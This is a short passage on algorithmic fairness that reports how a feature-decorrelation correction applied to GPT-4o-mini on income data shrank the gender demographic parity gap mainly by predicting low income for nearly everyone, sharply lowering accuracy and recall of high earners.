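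In the worst case, a remedy narrows a gap by making the model less accurate. Li and colleagues combined fine-tuning with conventional corrections, one of which removes the parts of each feature that are associated with the sensitive attribute. On the income data, this correction cut GPT-4o-mini's demographic parity difference between men and women from 0.168 to 0.017. However, overall accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.7%, and the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on low earners fell from 79.4% to 57.4%. About a quarter of the people in the dataset are high earners, so these figures imply that the share of high earners the model recognised fell from about 64% to about 15%. The disparity shrank mainly because the model predicted a low income for nearly everyone. The gap in true positive rates between men and women grew slightly, from 0.055 to 0.069.
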